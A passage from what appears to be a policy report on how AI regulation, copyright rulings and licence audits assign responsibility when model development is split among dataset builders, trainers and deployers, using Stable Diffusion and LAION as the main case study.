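Under California's law, Anthropic would be a frontier developer if even one of its models qualified as a frontier model. But most of the duties apply only to frontier models: the safety framework must cover them, the developer must publish a transparency report when it releases one, and it must report incidents involving them. California encourages incident reports for other models but doesn't require them. A leading company can therefore train one of these other models, test it, sell it to millions of people and owe no report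 on it, without involving any other firm. (Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway.) The whistleblower rules are broader, since staff may report a catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, whatever its size.

This gap would exist even if one company did every stage of development, so separation cannot be the cause. A firm that can build a leading model with, say, 6 × 10^25 operations is already below California's threshold, so it has no reason to split training among several entities to avoid it. The firm might still have a reason to do so in Europe, where the same model would be at six times the threshold for systemic risk.

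The 10^26-operation threshold will probably miss more models over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a rule of thumb that algorithms double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today will take 8 × 10^25 after one doubling. New models with that capability would then fall below the threshold, while older, less efficient models that are no more dangerous would still be covered. Lowering the threshold would catch the efficient models for a while, but it would also cover more of the weaker ones. For this reason, some people would rather regulate companies than models.

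Outsiders also cannot easily check which models are covered. Developers don't have to state in California's transparency report how much computing a model took, and Kaplan disclosed his figure voluntarily. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether other people can verify who is covered, and whether developers can tell if they are covered before training starts. It stopped accepting public comments on 1 June, six months before Kaplan's article, so commenters could not have used his figures.

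Kaplan was discussing another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that laboratories use limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements to decide when to pause. Loss reflects efficiency gains that a compute count misses, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of what they can do for a user. A company that did most of its work at that stage could improve its models without changing their pretraining loss.

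### California's training-data law

AB 2013, California's law on training data, has no compute or revenue threshold, so it can apply to a two-person firm. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and made available to Californians. Developers had to post a description of their training data by 1 January 2026, and must post one again before each later release or substantial modification. The description includes where the data came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them.

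California's AB 2013 defines "developer" broadly. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the term includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for use by members of the public. Retraining or fine-tuning counts as substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works or performs. Finch would therefore probably be a developer under AB 2013 if its recruitment model became available to Californians, although its fine-tuning is far too small to make it a provider in the EU.

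It is less clear what Finch has to describe. The duty concerns "the data used by the developer to train" the system, and Finch used only its interview transcripts. But the law also requires a summary of the datasets used in the system's development, which included Norrland's web pages. Limiting Finch's duty to the transcripts is the practical reading, because Finch has never seen those pages. This leaves no gap if Norrland has posted its own description. But if Norrland never offered its model to Californians, the chatbot could reach them with a public description of a few thousand transcripts and nothing about the billions of web pages used to develop the underlying model.

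Tallis writes standing instructions and trains no models, but it may also be a developer because it produces a service for the public. If so, it would have no training data of its own to describe. Textgrove is not covered because it builds datasets, not AI systems.

AB 2013 treats group companies differently from SB 53. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* excludes affiliates from "members of the public", so a company that builds a model only for its sister companies does not have to provide a description. It would have to provide one if it supplied the same model to the public through an independent firm. Universities have no specific exemption, but a model a university keeps for its own researchers would not be for public use. AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so enforcement depends on other laws, such as California's general law against unfair business practices.

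### South Korea: developers and firms that use their models

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places duties on two kinds of business. An "AI development business operator" develops AI and provides it to others. An "AI utilisation business operator" offers products or services using AI that a developer has supplied. If Pell and Vantry had been doing business in South Korea, Pell would be the developer and Vantry the utilisation operator. Vantry would have its own duties, such as telling users in advance that a service runs on generative AI and labelling the output.

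South Korea's safety duties for the largest systems depend on the cumulative computing used in training. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Other criteria are whether the system uses leading technology and whether it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Operators of such systems must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and be able to respond to accidents. Because the test refers to the system's cumulative training, it seems to count all the computing, regardless of who paid for it or carried it out. That would deal with Stratum and Alba better than California's wording does. It does not help with efficient models, which fall below the 10^26 threshold in South Korea too.

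The separate category of "high-impact" AI covers uses such as hiring and medical devices, regardless of the amount of computing involved. Its duties include risk management, human oversight and keeping records. The decree treats a utilisation operator as having met these duties if the developer already has and the operator doesn't significantly change the system's functions. This is sensible for a buyer like Tallis, as long as the developer complied for Tallis's intended use. The developer of a general model may never have considered recruitment, in which case Tallis would have no compliance to rely on.

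Revenue matters mainly for foreign firms, which must appoint a local representative if they exceed certain sales or user thresholds. The Act has no general exemption for universities, but a university that never provides its model to anyone is unlikely to count as a business operator. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Because the maximum fine is so low, even a clear allocation of duties may have little effect.

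### China: services to the public and models already on file

China's main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The provider is the organisation or person that offers the service, including through an API, even if it didn't train the model. There is no compute or revenue threshold. Vantry would be a provider if it sold the Chinese public access to Pell's model, and Pell might be one too if it supplied the model through an API.

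The Measures don't cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This exemption is simpler than the EU's because it depends on whether there is a public service, not on whether research was the only purpose. A company can use a model internally for profit and remain exempt. The Measures don't settle whether they cover a laboratory that puts its model's parameters online for anyone to download, which makes the model public but isn't obviously running a service.

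A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and be filed with the authorities. The regulator interprets this broadly, so it covers most public chatbots. A firm that simply calls a model already on file follows a lighter procedure, in which it must register its application with the local branch of the internet regulator and display the model's name and filing number. A firm that fine-tunes the model first would probably need its own filing, because it is no longer calling the version the authorities reviewed.

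The filing number links the product to the company that built the model, which none of the American laws does. If Tallis operated in Shanghai, a regulator looking at its chatbot could see whose model it used. The link is less useful for finding out about the data. The Measures require a provider that trains a model to use data and base models from lawful sources, so in principle Finch would be responsible for its choice of Norrland's model. But a lawful source may still be poorly documented, and Finch would have to rely on Norrland's account of what Textgrove collected.

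An earlier set of rules, on "deep synthesis" technology such as face-swapping and voice-cloning software, also covers companies that supply the technology behind a public service. These "technical supporters" must manage their training data securely, as the service provider must. A supplier of voice-cloning software can therefore have duties even if its name never appears on the finished app. Regulators have more difficulty with a supplier abroad that has released its model for free download and has no contract with anyone in China.

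## The Stable Diffusion pipeline and what courts have decided

Most AI laws are too new for judges to have applied them to development split across separate entities. Copyright law is older, and courts in Hamburg and London have used it to rule on parts of the chain that produced Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. A German non-profit built the dataset, university and company researchers trained the first versions, a British start-up paid for the computing, and many firms sold products based on the model.

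### Who built, paid for and released each version

The pipeline begins with Common Crawl, an American non-profit that copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download the archive. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, searched this archive for images with captions. It used CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to measure how well each image matched its caption, and kept the best matches. LAION published only the captions and links to the images, so anyone training on the dataset has to download the images from the original websites. Volunteers assembled the dataset for roughly $10,000, according to *LAION Roars*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

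Most of what we know about who did what comes from *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice's judgment in the picture agency's case against the start-up. LAION announced a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs in August 2021 and LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion, in March 2022. Around the time of the second announcement, Stability AI gave LAION free use of computers it had from Amazon.

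Stability made the same computers available to Robin Rombach and a colleague at CompVis, a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. CompVis had already published its own image model, and Patrick Esser of the company Runway had worked with the group on the method. The public documentation for the first Stable Diffusion models lists 150,000 chip-hours of training. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the market price of that training at about $600,000, sixty times the reported cost of the dataset.

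| Version | Who trained it | Who released it | Stability's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion, December 2021 | CompVis | CompVis | None |
| v1.1 to v1.4, August 2022 | CompVis and Runway researchers | CompVis, on its own pages | Computing, collaboration and publicity; access to the model through its own services |
| v1.5, October 2022 | Researchers continuing from v1.2 | Runway | Stability says it did not release this version |
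| v2.0 and v2.1, late 2022 | Stability, from scratch | Stability | All stages after LAION's dataset |
| XL, 2023 | Stability | Stability | The same |
| v1.6, November 2023 | Stability | Stability, through an API only | The same |

CompVis described the first models as "research artifacts" and advised against using them in products without further safety measures, although its licence allowed commercial use. On the day of the release, Stability directed users to DreamStudio, its own commercial website for the same model. By October 2022, DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, according to Mostaque, and people had downloaded the open version over 200,000 times.

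Rombach joined Stability as head of research that autumn, and Stability took over development. The documentation for the first two generations named the parts of LAION-5B that the developers had used and warned that the dataset contained adult material. The documentation for the XL models no longer described the training or mentioned such material. The project was more open when it was divided than when a single company controlled the training, probably because academics wrote the earlier documentation and Stability had not yet been sued.

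### The charge of data laundering

Andy Baio, an American writer and programmer, set out the best-known objection to such arrangements in September 2022, in a post called *AI Data Laundering* on his blog, Waxy. He began with Meta, which had trained a video generator partly on clips that University of Oxford researchers had scraped from the picture agency Shutterstock. He then turned to Stable Diffusion, where a company had also paid for some of the research. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

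1. Universities and non-profits may collect material that companies could not collect without legal risk.
2. They release the resulting datasets and models for anyone to use, including companies.
3. Companies build products with them, and sometimes fund the research in the first place.
4. Companies therefore gain the data without the duties and scrutiny that come with collecting it.

The second and third premises are true of Stable Diffusion. LAION recommended its dataset for research and advised against using it for finished products, but its licence allowed any use. Whether the first premise is true depends on copyright law.

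LAION gave a different motive from the one "laundering" implies. According to *LAION Roars*, Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher who helped found LAION, told Bloomberg that the volunteers didn't want large technology companies to be the only ones with access to large amounts of training data. The dates support his account, since LAION published its first dataset seven months before the earliest support from Stability that the judgment records. Stability may well have wanted data for a product, but it did not need to create LAION to get it.

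The trial also produced a message that comes close to describing the advantage Baio had in mind. Two weeks before the release, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, suggested in a chat with people from Stability and LAION that the academic model should have a different name from Stability's service. He reasoned that if somebody used the unfiltered model to make horrible images, it would be easier to say that the model was an academic project and not the service. He thought the separation would benefit both CompVis and Stability.

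They kept one name for both, so the message shows that someone close to the project saw how separation could protect a company's reputation, but not that Stability had divided the work for this reason. But a month later, Mostaque told The Verge that a research institute was releasing the model. This was accurate, and also convenient for Stability, which was offering the same model on its own website.

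### The EU's two exceptions for data mining

Collecting pictures usually means copying them, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of material to find patterns and other information.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
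| Purpose | Scientific research | Any data mining |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes; for material online, by machine-readable means |
| How long may they keep the copies? | As long as research requires, with suitable security | As long as the data mining requires |

Both exceptions require lawful access to the material. To count as a research organisation, a body must be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research, or have a state-recognised public-interest mission. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. The directive's recitals allow research organisations to work with private partners and use their technology, so a university doesn't lose the exception just because it uses a company's computers.

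A sponsor can therefore pay for a dataset and use it, provided that everyone else can use it too. If LAION had given LAION-5B to Stability six months before anyone else, that would have been preferential access. LAION instead published the dataset for everyone at once, which made its position much safer, however much Stability had contributed.

### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a photographer in Berlin, sued LAION after it downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website and compared the picture with its caption. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the agency's terms prohibited "automated programs" from downloading pictures. Despite that title, the dispute concerned the copying LAION did to build the dataset. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research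 Exception* (2024) makes clear that the dispute did not concern training or the images a model generates.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION on 27 September 2024 under section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 3. It accepted that building a dataset counts as research if the dataset is intended to help people gain knowledge later, even though a list of links contains no discovery. It also found that LAION had no commercial purpose, because it published the dataset free of charge.

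Kneschke objected that companies also used the dataset to develop their products. The judges found this irrelevant because a company's research is still research, even if the exception doesn't cover the company itself. He also pointed to LAION's links with Stability, including members who worked in the industry. The court replied that an organisation's funding does not decide whether a particular activity is commercial. Kneschke needed to show that a company both had decisive influence over LAION and got preferential access to its results, and he had not done so.

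The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Robert Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It held that LAION could rely on the research exception because it is a non-commercial association whose purpose is AI research, according to Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. The law firm Freshfields reports that the court also accepted LAION's defence under the general exception in Article 4, because the agency's opt-out was in ordinary language and not machine-readable. The court allowed a further appeal, which is pending at the Federal Court of Justice.

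The finding on Article 4 weakens Baio's first premise. Anyone may use that exception, so Stability would have had the same defence if it had downloaded the photograph itself for the same analysis, and would not have needed a non-profit to collect it.

If the agency had published a valid opt-out, LAION could still have copied the picture for research, but Stability could not have relied on Article 4. As more websites add machine-readable opt-outs, the difference between a research organisation and a company will matter more, so Baio's premise may be truer of future datasets than it was of this picture.

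Even then, LAION's research exception would not cover users of its links. A company that downloads the pictures to train a model makes new copies, and in the EU it needs its own defence for doing so. It benefits from LAION's sorting and scoring, but it must respect any valid opt-outs for the pictures.

A company avoids making those copies only if someone else also trains the model. If a university trains it and publishes the parameters, the company can sell a product without copying a picture. The copyright owner's claim against the company may then depend on whether the parameters themselves infringe. The Hamburg courts did not have to decide that question, but the High Court in London did.

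### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty began its English case in January 2023, alleging that Stability had used millions of Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Stability accepted that at least some of them had been used. But Getty dropped its main copyright claim before closing arguments because it had no evidence that any training had taken place in the UK. Stability maintained that all of it had happened on Amazon's servers abroad. Getty also dropped its copyright claim over generated images after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them.

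English law therefore remains unsettled on whether training without a licence infringes copyright. In a separate December 2025 ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court of Justice dismissed the abandoned claims but ordered the record to show that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could suggest the court had ruled on them. UK copyright law does not currently apply to training outside the UK, according to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026). A single company can benefit from this by renting servers in Virginia, without a separate research partner.

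Getty kept one copyright claim, about importing the finished model. UK law prohibits importing an "infringing copy" for business purposes. The term includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training required copying its pictures, so the resulting parameters were an infringing copy.

The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an article could be intangible, such as a downloaded file, but held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and Stable Diffusion's parameters never had. Stability's expert said that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded and the first models only 3.44 gigabytes, roughly one part in 64,000. Getty warned that this reading would let people copy works abroad and then import the benefits, but the judge did not think Parliament had intended the rule to cover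 a model that contains no copies.

Stable Diffusion is too small to store every picture it was trained on, but it could store some. Experts for both sides agreed that it can produce near-identical copies of training images, mostly when the same image appears many times in the data. Getty did not claim that this had happened to any of its pictures. A week after the London judgment, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the parameters therefore contained copies. The two rulings are compatible because the evidence was different, but a company cannot safely assume that parameters are always free of copyright claims.

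Who released the models also decided part of the case. Stability admitted that it had supplied the computing and helped launch the first models, and it referred to "our" model in emails to investors and suppliers. But the downloads were on CompVis's pages, which Stability's own announcements only linked to, and the licence named Rombach, Esser and contributors as the copyright owners. The judge found that Stability was not directly liable for those releases, so Getty's claims over them failed before she considered what was in the parameters.

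On her reasoning, Stability would not have been *directly* liable for infringement even if it had not just donated computing power but directed others to make and release the model, or commissioned or procured it. English law can hold people jointly liable when they procure an infringement or take part in a common plan, but Getty had expressly said it was not making that claim. The result therefore depends partly on what Getty chose to argue. Another claimant with the same emails could argue joint liability and might do better.

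Separation did not protect Stability from liability when it ran the model for users itself. Some generated images contained distorted versions of the watermarks of Getty and its iStock brand. Getty won part of its trade mark claim, including for images the first models generated on Stability's own services. Stability argued that users were responsible for what they generated. The judge replied that nobody wants a watermark across a picture, and only Stability had any meaningful control over whether one appeared, because the watermarks came from the training data.

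Responsibility therefore depended on who trained the model, who released it and who ran it. CompVis, not Stability, was responsible for releasing v1.4 as a free download. Stability was responsible for the results when it ran the same parameters on its own website.

Getty obtained permission to appeal on the import claim, and Stability was refused permission to appeal on the trade marks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week. No decision had been publicly reported by early December.

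A win for Getty would mainly affect downloadable models. People who use a model on a foreign server do not import it, so Stability could presumably keep offering a web version, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out. A win would therefore favour companies that keep their models closed. It would also leave the finding about CompVis's releases in place, unless Getty has that overturned too.

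In the United States, claimants usually describe the non-profits in their complaints but sue only the companies. The complaint that the artist Sarah Andersen and others filed in January 2023 explains in detail how LAION built its datasets but does not name LAION as a defendant. Getty's American complaint describes LAION as an organisation that Stability sponsors, but names only Stability as a defendant. More recently, the car photography company Evox sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

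There are ordinary reasons for leaving LAION out of these cases, since it is abroad, has little money and publishes links instead of pictures. But its absence makes the cases unlikely to settle what an American court would require of a dataset builder.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He used LAION's own scores to select entries likely to be pornographic, then compared them with databases of digital fingerprints from known abuse images, which let him search without viewing the material. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks, some by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, had confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, since many links no longer worked and fingerprint matching only detects images already in the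 databases.

In October 2021, five months before LAION announced the larger dataset, Abeba Birhane and colleagues had already found pornography, images of rape and racist content in its earlier one.

Nobody in the chain seems to have had a clear legal duty to look for such images before releasing the dataset or the model. Criminal law in Germany, the UK and the US prohibits possessing or distributing these images, but the offences generally depend on what a person knows or intends. US law requires online services to report abuse material they discover, but not to search for it. LAION labelled pictures that were likely unsafe and mostly left filtering to its users. According to the documentation for v2.0, Stability used those labels to filter its training data, but no such step appears in the documentation for the first models.

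The EU AI Act would not clearly have changed this. It gives dataset builders no duties, and CompVis might have been able to rely on the exemption for scientific research. The first models might also have fallen below the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, which is 10^23 operations. If each chip performed 1.2 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 150,000 chip-hours come to about 6.5 × 10^22. Even a provider above the threshold mainly has to describe, in its public summary, what it did to avoid or remove illegal content. The Act does not expressly require an ordinary model's provider to search the data for such content.

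A single company doing all the work would have been in much the same position, so dividing the work is not why the duty was missing. But the division made it easier for each participant to assume that another would check. LAION could call its dataset a research resource, CompVis could warn product makers to add safeguards, and Stability could say that others had released the model.

The copyright rulings barely address who should have checked the dataset for child abuse material. Getty wanted to refer to such material at trial, but the judge excluded those references from its case. The Hamburg case concerned whether LAION needed a photographer's permission. A dataset can meet every condition of the data-mining exceptions and still contain links to child abuse material, and checking for that material doesn't prevent copyright infringement.

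The rulings are more useful as examples of how judges assign responsibility among collaborators, but those conclusions may not carry over to safety law. Commissioning a model would not make a company directly liable for infringement, but a company that commissions a model and releases it as its own is the provider under the AI Act. On similar facts, Stability could therefore avoid direct copyright liability and still have safety or transparency duties.

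Copyright and safety can also favour opposite decisions about release. Publishing LAION-5B for everyone helped to show that no company had preferential access. But Thiel told Fortune (2023) that a scrape of the whole internet should have been limited to research, if used at all, and that an open release needed much more rigorous checks. Restricting access to vetted researchers would have been safer, and also lawful under the copyright exception, provided that no controlling sponsor got preferential access.

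Openness did have one safety benefit, which was that Thiel could examine LAION-5B because anyone could download it. Outsiders can't examine a company's private dataset, so the lack of similar findings about closed models is weak evidence about what their developers used.

LAION quickly withdrew its datasets once the finding became public, 404 Media reported. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links with help from child protection organisations. It could not withdraw the copies people already had, but it gave them a way to remove the same links.

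Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. The effect of the abuse images on those models is also hard to determine. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two even if its training data contained no abuse images. Thiel was particularly concerned about repeated copies of the same image, because they could reinforce a real victim's likeness. The experts in the Getty case identified such duplication in the training data as the main cause of memorisation.

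Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on v1.5 unless they had added safeguards. Stability said it had not released v1.5, and by then it had made explicit images harder to produce with its newer models. Runway removed v1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, nearly two years after publishing it. Other people had already copied the model to their own pages and built it into their own tools, and neither company could withdraw those copies.

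## Audits of open model and dataset repositories

Lawsuits and investigations have revealed much about how Stable Diffusion was developed, but few models get that much attention. Hugging Face, where Runway published v1.5, hosts more than two million models, and most of what outsiders can learn about them is on their public pages. A model's page can show a licence label, a list of training datasets and a model card, which describes what the model is for and how its developer trained it. Datasets have similar pages. Researchers have compared these pages on a large scale to see which terms and information are lost when datasets are used to train models and models are built into applications.

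A licence is often the only way a dataset builder can impose conditions on users it has no direct contact with. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache-2.0, allow almost any use as long as the licence text and credits stay attached. Share-alike licences require derivatives to keep the same terms, and non-commercial licences rule out business use. Some licences written for AI models also prohibit particular uses, such as surveillance. Private parties set all of these conditions, so dropping one may infringe copyright or break a contract without breaching any AI law.

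### Dataset licences traced to their sources

Later audits build on *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), whose team worked with legal experts to trace popular datasets back to their creators. On GitHub or Hugging Face, 72 percent of the datasets had no specified licence. The team cut that share to 30 percent by looking up the original sources, so more than half of the missing licences existed but weren't shown on the hosting sites. Of the Hugging Face licences the team analysed, 66 percent allowed a different category of use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one.

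In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues at LG AI Research took the tracing further. They built a software agent that looks up a dataset's sources, then the sources of those sources, until it finds no more. They started with 3,612 datasets, including the 3,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face, and ended up with 17,429 datasets, websites, models and tools. Judged by their own licences, 2,852 datasets looked safe for commercial use, but only 605 of them (21 percent) still did after tracing.

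That drop depends heavily on the scoring. The agent marks each item from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk) on criteria such as the right to modify the data. A dataset's own score is the weighted sum Σ w_c R_c, where R_c is its mark on criterion c and w_c is that criterion's weight. The traced score replaces each R_c with the lowest mark among the dataset and its sources on that criterion. If a dataset has a 5 for the right to modify and its three sources have 5, 4 and 1, its traced mark is 1.

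A cautious lawyer might want such a rule, but it means that finding more sources can only lower a score. The rule also ignores quantity, so a dataset that takes 200 sentences out of a million from a restricted source gets the same mark as one that copies the source entirely. Material from the open web falls into the highest risk class, although the EU's general data-mining exception would cover much of it. The 21 percent is therefore better read as the share that would satisfy a very careful company than as the share that is lawful.

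In a test on 216 datasets, the agent scored 81 percent for finding sources and 96 percent for finding licence terms, compared with 64 and 88 percent for lawyers working alone. Kim and colleagues class 10,917 items as open to redistribution, with or without conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the 8,072 items for which they found licence terms.

### How a restriction disappears

The wukong100m dataset's licence prohibits commercial use and derivatives. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) found 89 models downstream of it, none of which had a licence of the same restrictive type.

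A dataset's ban on commercial use can be lost in two ordinary steps. First, someone trains a model on wukong100m, which has such a ban, and creates a page for the model on Hugging Face. The publisher enters the training data and chooses the model's licence separately, so the dataset's restriction doesn't carry over automatically. Second, a developer builds an application with the model, reads the model's label and picks a licence for the new code. The developer's customers would have to go back two pages to find the ban. If a single company had trained the model and built the application, it would at least have had the dataset's licence in its own files.

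The publishers in this example were fairly open, since the audit could find their models only because their pages disclosed the dataset. They also may not have broken the licence. The High Court in London found no copies of Getty's pictures in Stable Diffusion's parameters, and if the same is true of these models, a ban on derivatives might not cover them. Copying the dataset to train a commercial model would be harder to defend.

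A restriction can also disappear when a dataset changes hands, because it bound only the party that agreed to it. UltraFeedback, a dataset for training chatbots, has an MIT licence. Kim and colleagues traced part of it to GPT-4, and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models. The dataset's builders presumably accepted those terms when they used GPT-4. A company that downloads the finished dataset has accepted only the MIT licence, so OpenAI would probably struggle to enforce its terms against that company. The restriction would have applied if the company had generated the same data with its own OpenAI account, so dividing the work here changes what the company may legally do as well as what the licence label shows.

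A license label offers little protection when the material was unlawful from the start. *Don't Trust the Label* describes how Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT license label although the rights holders had given no such permission. A US federal court later held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

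### From parent models to derivatives

Most models on Hugging Face that name a parent are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models and reconstructed their family trees in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One IBM model had 146 descendants over several generations.

They found 320,065 links in which a derivative could have inherited its parent's licence. The label changed in 15 percent of them, mostly from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive or share-alike ones. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits certain uses. When a derivative of a Gemma model had a different label, that label was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those terms.

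On average, a derivative's model card was also about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30 percent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that the fine-tuning software generated at least part of those cards.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. They may be right, but carelessness would explain the data equally well, and 85 percent of the links kept the same licence. A changed licence label isn't always a violation, since a model's owner can release a later version on new terms. A short card may also be enough if it points to the parent's page and describes what changed, which is roughly what the EU asks of a modifier that counts as a provider. The shorter card becomes a problem if the parent's page disappears or was poor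 to begin with.

The study counts every link equally, so a student's upload with three downloads has the same weight as a model that thousands of firms use. It also relies on publishers to name the parent model. If a company fine-tuned a model and hid where it came from, the new model would not appear as a derivative.

Cen and colleagues map relationships between companies instead of models, and their data run to October 2026. They began with 36 large model developers, searched Google for news and company announcements month by month, and used a language model to extract the relationships. This method finds investments, partnerships and supply deals that never appear on a model's page. But coverage is densest around the large developers, and filtering out organisations that appear only once or twice removes more than half of them. A two-person firm like Finch, which downloads a model without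 telling anyone, would probably be missing. The map can show that one company supplies another, but not whether the documentation came with the model.

### From models to applications

The largest losses appear when developers put models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence data for about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models. To study applications, they selected 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for projects that used them. They parsed the code to check that each project loaded the model rather than just mentioning it. Of 362,424 links with known licences, 35.5 percent had a conflict under the study's rules.

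Other rules give very different results for the same data.

| Link | Conflicts by the study's own rules | By the rules of the EU's licensing tool | By an earlier study's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The main reason is that the older rules do not cover licences written for AI models. Permissively licensed applications that use models with AI licences account for 85 percent of the conflicts in the 35.5 percent figure. Without these cases, the rate falls to about 5 percent.

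The number of real breaches depends on what the applications contain. As Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge, AI licences commonly let a developer put its own code under different terms, provided it includes the model's original licence. They scanned the projects for licence files and found very few AI licences, so many developers probably did leave them out. But if a project's code only fetches the model from Hugging Face when a user runs it, the developer has not distributed a copy and may not have had to include the licence. The true rate of breaches is probably well below 35.5 percent, though 3.2 percent is too low if it excludes AI licences altogether.

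*Don't Trust the Label* tracks licence terms from dataset to application in 232,270 chains. Where permissive terms applied at the start, they survived to the end in 95 percent of cases. Every type of licence with stronger conditions survived in less than 7 percent. Share-alike terms, for example, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has an AI licence, but 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known licence did not carry it.

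Counting chains gives popular models heavy weight. MiniLM, a small model that helps software search text by meaning, lists 21 training datasets, and 1,656 applications use it. If all of those are in the sample, this one model produces 21 × 1,656 = 34,776 chains, or 15 percent of the total, and a single correction to its page could change the results considerably. This concentration also makes the problem easier to fix, because the top tenth of datasets without a licence account for almost 90 percent of the cases in which a model trained on such a dataset nevertheless has a definite licence.

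An earlier audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked the easiest case, in which the dataset, model and application are all labelled with permissive licences. These licences require little more than including their text and a copyright notice.

| | Number checked | Full licence text present | Text and copyright notice present |
|---|---|---|---|
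| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Among 462 datasets and models from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample, only seven had both the licence text and a notice. Those organisations include companies that have many lawyers and little to gain from omitting an MIT licence. The better results for applications suggest that the difference comes from habit, since developers on GitHub are used to adding a licence file, while Hugging Face asks for a label. This is some evidence against treating missing paperwork as deliberate avoidance.

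According to the audit, reuse without the licence text may fall outside the licence and become infringement. That risk is mostly theoretical when a company has labelled its own model "MIT", because it would probably struggle to sue someone who relied on the label. The risk is more serious when the publisher never owned the rights it claimed to grant.

### When missing documentation is a breach

Only 7.1 percent of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 named their training datasets in their page metadata, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. This makes it much harder to trace a model's origins. It also limits the licence audits, which can follow a chain from a dataset to a model only if the model's publisher has named the dataset.

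But most of those models are little used. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 to select the 200 most downloaded models of each week. The resulting 2,875 models are about 0.15 percent of those on the site but account for half of its downloads. Trained annotators checked by hand what the developers had disclosed.

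| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| No documented licence | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

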